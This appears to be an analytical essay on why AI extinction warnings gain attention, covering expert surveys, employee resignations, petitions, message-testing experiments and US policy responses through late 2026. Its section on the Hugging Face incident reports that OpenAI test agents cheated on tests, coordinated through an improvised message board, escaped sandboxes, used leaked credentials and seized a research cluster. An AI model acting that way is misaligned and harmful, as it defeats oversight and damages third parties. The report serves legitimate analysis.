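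The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with the ideas behind the warnings, and 63% of all respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Bostrom's argument that most goals give a machine a reason to seek power. Field infers that explaining the ideas better would help. But scepticism could be causing the unfamiliarity, since people who find an argument silly seldom read further. Only about 10% of the people he emailed replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. Both surveys suggest that Hinton and Bengio are more alarmed than the typical researcher, and that a large proportion of researchers share their concern to some degree.

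LeCun's dissent matters because his credentials match those of Hinton and Bengio, with whom he shared the Turing Award. He puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at effectively zero. He argues that language models lack a real understanding of the physical world and that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. An outsider who relied on the award alone would find two of the three winners warning of extinction and one disagreeing, which is a weak basis for policy.

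Criticism of the arguments has been better than criticism of the signatories. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals. But the warnings also require that AI systems would want power enough to accept permanently disempowering humanity to get it, and he denies that the usefulness of power shows this. Money would help him with many of his own goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A standard example in the literature is a machine that gives everyone tumours to cure cancer quickly. When Thorstad proposed this to the language model GPT-4o, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

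That answer shows that the model can recognise the wrong action, but it is weaker evidence about what an agent will do in the middle of a long task, as the British test of Claude suggests. Thorstad could fairly reply that lying to one software maintainer is far from disempowering humanity, and nobody has produced evidence that one would lead to the other. His criticism gives good reason to distrust confident predictions of extinction, but little reason to assign the risk a probability near zero.

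### Did the company heads sign out of self-interest?

Shortly before signing the extinction statement, Altman threatened to take OpenAI out of Europe over the EU's planned AI law (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). Critics suspected that he and the other executives wanted to advertise how powerful their products were, to keep regulators talking about the distant future, or to win rules that small rivals could not afford.

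The suspicion cannot explain why Hinton signed, since he had left Google, or why many academics with no product to sell did. Events in California give it some support as an account of the executives. SB 1047 addressed the risks that Altman and Hassabis had called a global priority, and both their companies opposed it. Anthropic, after winning amendments, said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The bill exempted cheaper models and so would have spared small competitors. The two companies' opposition therefore counts against the idea that they wanted rules in order to crush those competitors.

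So the executives' signatures deserve little weight as costly signals, though the executives may have been sincere. Amodei had worked on AI safety since at least 2016, long before he had a company to promote, and people can believe a technology is dangerous while trusting themselves to build it more than they trust their rivals or a legislature. Self-interest can also lead companies to play down risks. Nick Clegg, president of global affairs at Meta, which had as much to lose from new rules as anyone, argued that present problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions.

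### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, quoted in The Herald, called the story of superintelligent AI a familiar Hollywood plot that is "nonetheless false". Others, such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, have objected mainly that the story diverts attention from misinformation, biased systems and the loss of privacy. This objection concerns both motives and attention, but only the claim about attention is easy to check.

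Swoboda and colleagues break down the critics' argument that extinction warnings distract from AI's present harms, and find little evidence for most of its steps. Investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that better than warnings of extinction do. Biden's order covered bias and fraud as well as catastrophe. In 2024 Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk, the reverse of what the critics would expect. One member of the team works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the group is not neutral. But anyone can check these examples, and an experiment on members of the public also supports their conclusion.

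Concern about AI's present harms and concern about its catastrophic risks can also support each other. Many signatories of the pause letter cared mostly about present harms and used the letter to draw attention to them, though it was about larger ones. The agenda at Bletchley included bias and election interference. Rules that make companies test their models and report accidents would help with both kinds of harm.

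There are trade-offs, though. Swoboda and colleagues concede that cleaning biased material out of training data might do nothing to prevent a loss of control, so a safety team with a fixed budget has to choose between the two goals. Speakers with limited time also have to choose which risks to cover. Futurism relays a journalist's complaint about a talk in which Bengio discussed AIs that might one day deceive their creators and catastrophes three to 20 years away. Bengio warned that powerful people could use AI to sway public opinion, but did not mention the fake videos already doing so.

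## Warnings from employees of AI companies

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio know how neural networks learn, but neither works for a frontier AI company. Employees of these companies use the most capable models before anyone else and hear what their colleagues say in private. If inside knowledge could attract attention as fame does, senior employees who resign in protest should get the most attention.

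Three resignations don't fit that expectation. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future AI, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His post drew 6.1 million views, according to Lichtenberg. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team, warning that "the world is in peril". His warning drew about 1 million views in two days. Jacob Coxon's post of 8 September 2026 had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Leike's, as the blogger paddo (2026) noted in *I Agree With Jacob*.

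Coxon was the least senior of the three. He was 27 and had worked for three years on pretraining, the first stage of training a model, but had spent only the last four months of that time at Anthropic. CNN's report, *‘Gambling with our lives’* by Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, calls him "relatively junior".

Coxon didn't reveal much either. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) quotes another journalist's complaint that he had disclosed nothing non-public about either company's practices. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he was worried about what the race would lead to. His inside knowledge was mostly about opinions. He wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but "I hear the same people express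 fear privately".

### The Hugging Face incident

By September the public had a real example of AI agents escaping control. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. One of the tests had 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. The company ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what the agents did:

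1. They left notes for one another on an internal server for installing software, which became a message board, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately.
2. They used flaws in the same server to reach the internet.
3. Some of them looked for test answers on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They found login details that users had accidentally made public, and shared them.
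4. They ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.
5. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and the company connected it to Hugging Face the next day. An independent investigation by the evaluation group METR found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack and about 1,200 had used the message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Anthropic made a similar announcement about its own models around a week after OpenAI's.

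The agents were only trying to pass a test. Most had already found the answers by cheating, but kept going because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check their method. Still, some abandoned their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This was a small but real example of the resource-gathering that Bostrom predicted. The agents were clumsy and got in one another's way, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards for the test. The incident is good evidence that companies can lose control of their agents for days, but it does little to show that such agents could overpower a government.

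Inside knowledge can be incomplete. A team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement warned that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. It asked the US government to back an international project to create the technical and governance "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI ...".

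The website lists 1,171 signatories. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Leike, who had moved to Anthropic, also signed.

The statement asked for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed it. Their employees therefore risked little by signing, so the signatures are weak evidence of conviction. They are better evidence of the companies' predicament. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Employees are well placed to know this about their own employers, while outsiders could previously only infer it.

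### Why Coxon's post spread

Lichtenberg considers public anger about data centres the main cause, but that anger was recent. Polls showed opinion on data centres split roughly three ways until February and March 2026, when a majority turned against them. By September, 77% of respondents in one survey were worried about their electricity rates. Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning, and Leike had resigned long before. Forlini gives more weight to the Hugging Face incident because it involved acts that would be crimes if a person committed them.

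Both explanations are plausible, but neither is enough, because other warnings came at about the same time. *Pacing the Frontier* came out after the incident and after opinion had turned. In the week Coxon resigned, Pachocki warned in a blog post that AI was advancing faster than researchers' ability to monitor and control it. He was far more senior than Coxon and still had access to OpenAI's newest models, yet Forlini thought Coxon's warning might be the first to reach the mainstream.

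| Warning | Who gave it | After the incident? | After opinion turned on data centres? | Did they leave a job? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, May 2023 | Turing Award winner | No | No | Yes |
| Leike, May 2024 | Senior safety researcher | No | No | Yes |
| Sharma, February 2026 | Safety researcher | No | As it was turning | Yes |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Over 1,100 employees, including a chief executive | Yes | Yes | No |
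| Pachocki, September 2026 | OpenAI's chief scientist | Yes | Yes | No |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Junior researcher | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Prestige explains the size of each warning's audience poorly, because the least eminent person in the table had the largest audience. Inside access doesn't explain it much better, since everyone in the table had worked at a leading AI company. Only Coxon's warning combined a resignation with the incident and the hostile public mood. But this pattern rests on a single success, and his post also differed from the others in ways the table doesn't show.

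One difference was that a more senior colleague publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at over 10% within a decade and said Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. (CNN mistakenly reported his estimate as under 10%.) Gold and colleagues say the attention began with this reply, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* says it made the warning "vastly more explosive". Two other Anthropic researchers also backed Coxon. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and then published a plan to keep building AI.

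Coxon had claimed that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone, and that they are right to worry. His colleagues' replies are excellent evidence for the first claim, because they were describing their own beliefs. The replies add much less support for the second, because these researchers work at the same company and have heard the same arguments. Anyone who had read the 2023 extinction statement already knew about the first claim, but most people evidently had not read it.

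Coxon also used plain words and planned his publicity. Gizmodo reports that he gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before posting, and he then went on a media tour. Chance probably helped too. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously, and availability cascades grow through this kind of repetition. If his warning spread mainly because of his resignation, his plain words and his colleagues' support, later warnings with the same features should spread almost as far, but most will not if the main cause was a cascade.

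### Warning while holding shares

People who suspect company heads of using talk of extinction as advertising also suspect their employees, who usually own shares. This suspicion was especially strong in September because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that Axios thought might reach $2 trillion. The sale on 19 November was the largest on record, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The warnings evidently didn't deter investors, although this doesn't show that anyone meant them as advertising.

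Coxon had an unusually good answer to the suspicion that such warnings are meant to raise a company's valuation. He resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and said that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had accused that company of recklessness too, and had suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on improving AI models, which would probably make those shares less valuable.

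Coxon's decision to give up the shares is evidence of sincerity. Shares are worth little to someone who expects to be dead by 2030, so a sincere believer would be giving up less than it seems, and less than someone who was only pretending to be afraid.

Hubinger and the others who stayed have not given up anything comparable. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Founders Pledge to Donate 80% of Wealth as AI Risks Mount*. The pledge reduces how much they personally gain from a high share price but does not remove the bias, because someone who plans to give away a fortune may still want it to be large.

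Owning shares in an AI company can make an employee's warning more credible, depending on what the employee asks for. An employee who owns shares and asks for a law that would halt the company's main project is arguing against their own financial interest, whereas one who says the company's product could kill everyone and asks for nothing may be helping to sell it. By this test, the employees who endorsed a bill to ban superintelligence deserve more weight than the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, whose employers had endorsed the request.

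### The intelligence explosion paper

On 28 September more than 20 researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), in which they asked whether AI systems that do AI research could compress years of progress into months. They included leading scientists, such as Hinton and Bengio, and company insiders, such as Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Eric Horvitz, co-chair of the sceptical 2009 panel, was also an author. Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity.

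Chan and colleagues describe the same loop that Good did in 1965, in which AI systems design better AI systems, but with figures to support it. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Chan and colleagues measure this with *r*, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress fades if *r* is below 1, continues at a steady rate if *r* equals 1, and accelerates if *r* is above 1. Estimates from three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

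A simple example shows why acceleration matters so much. Suppose that the first doubling of AI's efficiency took six months, and each later doubling took 80% as long as the one before:

time for ten doublings = 6 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) / (1 − 0.8) ≈ 27 months

At a steady pace, the same ten doublings would take five years.

Several things could prevent an intelligence explosion. Researchers need computing power for experiments, and if those experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited data suggest that no explosion is possible. Training runs could also slow progress, since one can take three months or more. Tasks that AI can't do would slow the rest of the work too. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old speed, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Chan and colleagues accept that the gains so far are too small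 to start an explosion.

This warning is more useful than the 2023 statement because other researchers can dispute each step. Some of the evidence came from inside access, which fame could not have supplied. But outsiders can't easily check figures a company reports about itself, and the paper's first request was that governments consider requiring standard reports on how far AI research is automated. It also proposed preparing emergency plans for a loss of control and ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres.

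### What happened in Washington

Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon within a day, with a letter that cited Coxon's post and invited senators to a private briefing on 16 September. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Sanders also wanted to discuss "this recent incident", meaning the attack on Hugging Face. The letter is some evidence of the post's influence. But Sanders was already proposing a pause in AI development in August, so the post didn't change his opinion. It gave him an occasion to raise the issue and probably a larger audience.

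Although a junior employee had drawn the public's attention, Sanders invited Hinton, a Nobel laureate, to explain the danger to senators, along with the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face incident. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, notes that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak.

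On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then need the department's approval before releasing an advanced system, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

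The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive people, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Current models can already deceive people, so a broad reading of this clause might outlaw products in everyday use. Opponents, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Casar answered that no other industry sets rules according to its own tolerance for risk. The bill did not yet have a number when its sponsors unveiled it, and Cappelletti considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

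President Trump changed his tone more than his policy. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Eight days later he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that whoever won superintelligence would win. On 4 October he announced a task force on AI under the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

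Political timing explains these events better than any scientist's influence does. Over the summer, before Coxon resigned, the governors of Texas (a Republican) and Pennsylvania (a Democrat) had moved to restrict data centres. Congressional elections were due in November, and possible presidential candidates for 2028 were hurrying to publish plans for AI. The paper by Chan and colleagues came out five days after the Sanders–Casar bill, so it can't have prompted the bill. If the warnings had persuaded Trump, he would probably have accepted some binding rule by late November, but he was still rejecting strong regulation.

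### The companies discuss a limit

Some employees of AI companies have an advantage over Hinton because they control training runs. OpenAI delayed some training after the Hugging Face incident. It paused work on its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Both decisions immediately followed an incident. The warnings may have made the company more willing to act, but they had not stopped the training by themselves.

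On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further and proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Pachocki had suggested a yardstick called perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next words probabilities of *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

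perplexity = (1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4. An agreement could therefore set a perplexity that no company's model may go below until the company has proved its safeguards.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a perplexity limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could make their agents much better at writing software or breaking into it even if perplexity stayed above the limit.

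Kaplan and Pachocki had both signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July and were now debating how to build one of the tools it called for. Their debate is the clearest sign that the employees' statement had an effect, although neither company has yet accepted a binding limit. Despite his objections, Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate.

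## What surveys and experiments show about who gives the warning

Jacob Coxon's warning seems to have reached far more people than Geoffrey Hinton's did, but they spoke in different years and used different words, and the public mood was different. An experiment can remove such differences by giving randomly chosen groups the same text under different names, as Huber and colleagues did with a finance paper. Most research on warnings about AI has instead varied the topic, the outlet or the date.

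### Who thinks of AI without prompting

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for public awareness of such risks, has asked Americans four times to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. The question does not mention AI, and Otto, who reported the results for the Observatory, counted anyone who listed AI, robots or computers as aware of the risk from AI. Each wave surveyed 300 adults through Prolific, a website that finds survey participants. The share counted as aware was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest wave.

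The timing gives little support to the idea that famous scientists caused the rise. Between the second and third waves, Hinton left Google, hundreds of experts signed the extinction statement and Britain held its summit, but the share rose only from 12% to 15%. With 300 people per wave, that could easily be chance. The earlier rise from 7% to 12% followed the release of ChatGPT, though the pause letter also came out in those months. The later rise from 15% to 24% is too large to be chance, but the period included both Hinton's Nobel Prize and the release of much more capable AI models.

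Otto calls the method rough because some participants did not take the questions seriously or contradicted themselves. The trend is more trustworthy than the 24% figure, since careless answers should affect every wave about equally.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examines worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the extinction statement came out, but the Bletchley summit had little effect on them. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Search data are volatile and are a poor measure of lasting concern. Still, they suggest that the statement drew some attention to extinction without making many people curious about regulation.

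### Articles, videos and the Hawking clip

Alexia Georgiadis of the Observatory tested whether particular news items change people's minds. Ten groups of 50 American or Dutch adults answered questions about extinction, read an article or watched a video, and then answered the same questions again (Otto 2023, *Paper Summary*). Across all 500 people, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Depending on the item, between 26% and 64% of a group either added AI to their list of dangers or moved it higher.

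The main weakness of Georgiadis's study is that it had no control group. People who have just read about AI destroying humanity will still have it in mind a few minutes later, and they can guess which answer the researchers hope for. Georgiadis did not check whether the effect lasted. The participants also came from Prolific, and Peter Wildeford pointed out in a comment on the summary that its users are unusually liberal and educated.

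One of the most effective items was a CNN video with Stephen Hawking's name in its title. Hawking is not the main speaker, as Jakub Kraus, a reader of the summary, noted. From 1:20 to its end at 5:51, the video is an interview with the documentary film-maker James Barrat. Another reader suggested that Hawking's reputation as a genius might explain the video's effect, but Barrat's skill as a speaker is at least as plausible an explanation. A CNBC article that was mostly about Hawking had unremarkable effects, so the comparison gives no good evidence that his fame persuaded anyone.

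The Existential Risk Observatory repeated the test in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven new items, again with 50 people per item.

| Item | Moved AI up their list or added it | Rise in average estimate of extinction | Rise in concern (scale of 0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist on how to stop AI "going rogue" | 52% | 8 points | 1.5 |
| Stuart Russell on CNN | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
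| Gary Marcus, a New York University professor, on CNBC | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky in Time | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| Barten and Yampolskiy in Time | Between 30% and 48% | 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News article about Hinton | About 30% | 4 points | 0.9 |
| Fox News video about the White House's response | About 30% | 8 points | 0.7 |

Hinton was the most eminent scientist on the list, yet the article about him did worse on all three measures than the essay by Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist. But the two pieces also differed in outlet and wording, so this does not show that eminence is useless. Only 55% of the people who read the Hinton article had some trust in Fox News, while more than 80% trusted the outlets that did best. Hinton had said that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity, whereas Yudkowsky demanded that the world shut down AI development.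 And with groups of 50, even the gap between 48% and 30% could be due to chance.

A speaker without a famous scientist's standing can also change a live audience's views. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who had written a book with Yudkowsky arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, spoke at Harvard and answered objections from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) matched 89 people's answers from before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies went largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%.

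Nine of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject beforehand raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. This is what one would expect if the arguments themselves persuaded people, because the experts had probably heard them already. But the groups were tiny, the audience had chosen to attend, there was no control group, and the speaker helped write up the results.

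### Company heads or a real incident

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports two rounds of focus groups in which liberal and conservative men and women turned a dial up or down as they listened, to show how they felt about each part of a message. The late July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

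For the August round, the researchers removed the three names and told the story of the OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious concluded that the new script worked with both liberals and conservatives because talk of catastrophic risks no longer sounded like fearmongering.

A real incident may well persuade people better than a famous name, but this design cannot isolate the effect of the messenger. Most importantly, the researchers replaced testimony with evidence rather than one messenger with another. They also changed other parts of the script, replacing the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is dehumanising and acknowledging that the danger sounded like science fiction. In addition, they ran the second round weeks later, when the full extent of the incident had become known.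 A test of the messenger would keep the script the same and randomly attribute the warning to Musk, Hinton or nobody.

Musk, Altman and Amodei also run companies that sell AI, so conservatives' distrust of them may not extend to a university scientist. The results are impressions from focus groups, which are too small to measure how common a reaction is among voters.

The July groups supported six proposed policies, including government testing and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners may therefore be able to win support for rules that would reduce the danger without convincing people that AI could kill everyone.

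### A scientist and a journalist

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly varied the messenger, though their subject was energy use. They recruited a representative sample of 2,142 Americans and gave most of them a short text saying that AI either helps or harms the environment. The text came from either a scientist or a journalist. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The table shows the difference between the average rating for each text and the control group's average.

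| Message | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content of the message mattered a great deal and the messenger hardly at all. The messenger made a statistically significant difference to only one outcome, which was how much people wanted a refrigerator with AI in it. That was probably a fluke. If researchers compare two messengers on 14 unrelated outcomes, and the messenger really makes no difference, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level is

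1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%

This is the best-designed study of messengers here, but it provides less evidence about elite endorsement than it seems to. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions had some scientific authority. The scientist was also an ordinary researcher, not a Nobel laureate like the one named in the study by Huber and colleagues. And people can partly judge for themselves whether computers use a lot of electricity, while Goldman's account of expertise implies that a name should matter most for claims outsiders cannot check, such as whether a future AI system would try to seize power.

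### Extinction compared with jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested which dangers make people want to act. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans using 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked that theme fourth of the six.

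The method measures only relative appeal, so a message can come last and still persuade people. The survey took place before the Hugging Face incident, which gave the August focus groups a concrete example of AI escaping control. The researchers compared themes without attaching famous names to them. Their closest test of endorsement was a set of messages that appealed to consensus. On jobs and children, these did less well than messages that only described the risk.

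Even if extinction is an unpopular theme, warnings about it might still draw attention away from AI's present problems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Different groups saw five headlines about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

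Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which people considered more likely than extinction whichever headlines they had seen. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found no such drop.

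Hoes and Gilardi's results are good evidence that a few headlines do not make the public forget about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about governments, because survey respondents can rate both kinds of danger highly, but a minister drafting a single bill has to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi did not compare warnings from different messengers either.

### When scientists take sides

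Some endorsements damage the endorser. The journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. The following summer, Zhang tested the effect on 4,260 Americans, half of whom read about the endorsement and half about the journal's new visual design (*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, 2023).

Reading about the endorsement reduced Trump supporters' trust that Nature was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations, a large effect, and made them less willing to use its information. When Zhang offered articles about how well vaccines worked against new coronavirus variants, about 37% of Trump supporters in the control group asked for Nature's, compared with about 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. Biden supporters' trust rose only slightly, and Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of either candidate.

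Trump supporters also trusted American scientists in general a little less after reading about the endorsement. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024) reanalysed the data in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*. They confirmed the loss of trust in Nature, but found weaker evidence that trust in scientists in general had fallen.

Zhang's study is a limited guide to AI mainly because backing a candidate is different from warning of a danger. Zhang cites an earlier experiment by Kotcher and colleagues in which climate scientists lost little or no credibility by advocating policies. Scientists may therefore lose little trust by warning about AI, and even calling for a law may be fairly safe. The risk probably grows when a law becomes one party's project. Trump supporters who had thought Nature very unlikely to endorse a candidate lost two to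 three times as much trust in it as those who were sure that it had endorsed one, so scientists with a reputation for neutrality may lose the most trust.

### Officials, and the scientists who warned them

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected local officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, with increases from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

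The second survey ran in May and June 2023, while Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement were in the news. But ChatGPT had also come out between the surveys, and Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out other influences. Comparing officials who answered just before the statement of 30 May with those who answered just after would show its effect more clearly. Extinction also seems not to have been the only reason the officials changed their minds, since 83% expected more surveillance and 69% expected more misinformation.

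Scientists who have warned of earlier dangers give similar weight to events. For *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases*, Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues (2019) at Johns Hopkins University interviewed 20 experts who had helped make nuclear winter, bioterrorism or climate change a public issue. The bioterrorism experts had struggled to convince policymakers until the anthrax letters of 2001. The climate experts found that Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy made the danger seem real. The nuclear winter researchers benefited from the environmental and disarmament movements, though the Reagan administration's hostility cost some of them funding.

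The interviews also suggest that so many public warnings may come from eminent scientists partly because they have less to lose. Speaking out on nuclear policy seemed "suicidal" for a junior scientist's career but less risky for a tenured professor. If taking a personal risk to give a warning makes it more credible, a junior scientist's warning should be more believable, provided people hear it.

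The researchers mostly interviewed people who had succeeded in drawing attention to a danger, and asked some of them about events 35 years earlier. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what giving a warning is like than of what makes a warning succeed.

### The missing experiment

No study appears to have shown people the same warning about AI extinction attributed to different people. So nobody knows whether the warning would be more convincing from Hinton than from an unknown researcher, or whether Yann LeCun's disagreement would cancel the effect. It is also unknown whether people believe employees more after they resign, and whether a famous name's advantage would last a month, which it did not in Hovland and Weiss's old experiment.

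Such an experiment would be easy to run. For a reliable test (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level), the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

where *p* is the share of people who find the warning convincing and *d* is the difference that the researchers want to detect. If about half of people are convinced, groups of 50 can reliably detect only a gap of about 28 percentage points, which is why the Observatory's comparisons of individual articles and videos say so little. Detecting a gap of five points would take 1,600 people per group. Three versions of the warning, from Hinton, from an unknown researcher and from nobody in particular, would therefore need 4,800 people, exactly as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their third experiment.

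Testing the effect on national politicians would be much harder. The US Congress has only 535 voting members, so even if all of them took part, an experiment could not reliably detect a five-point difference.
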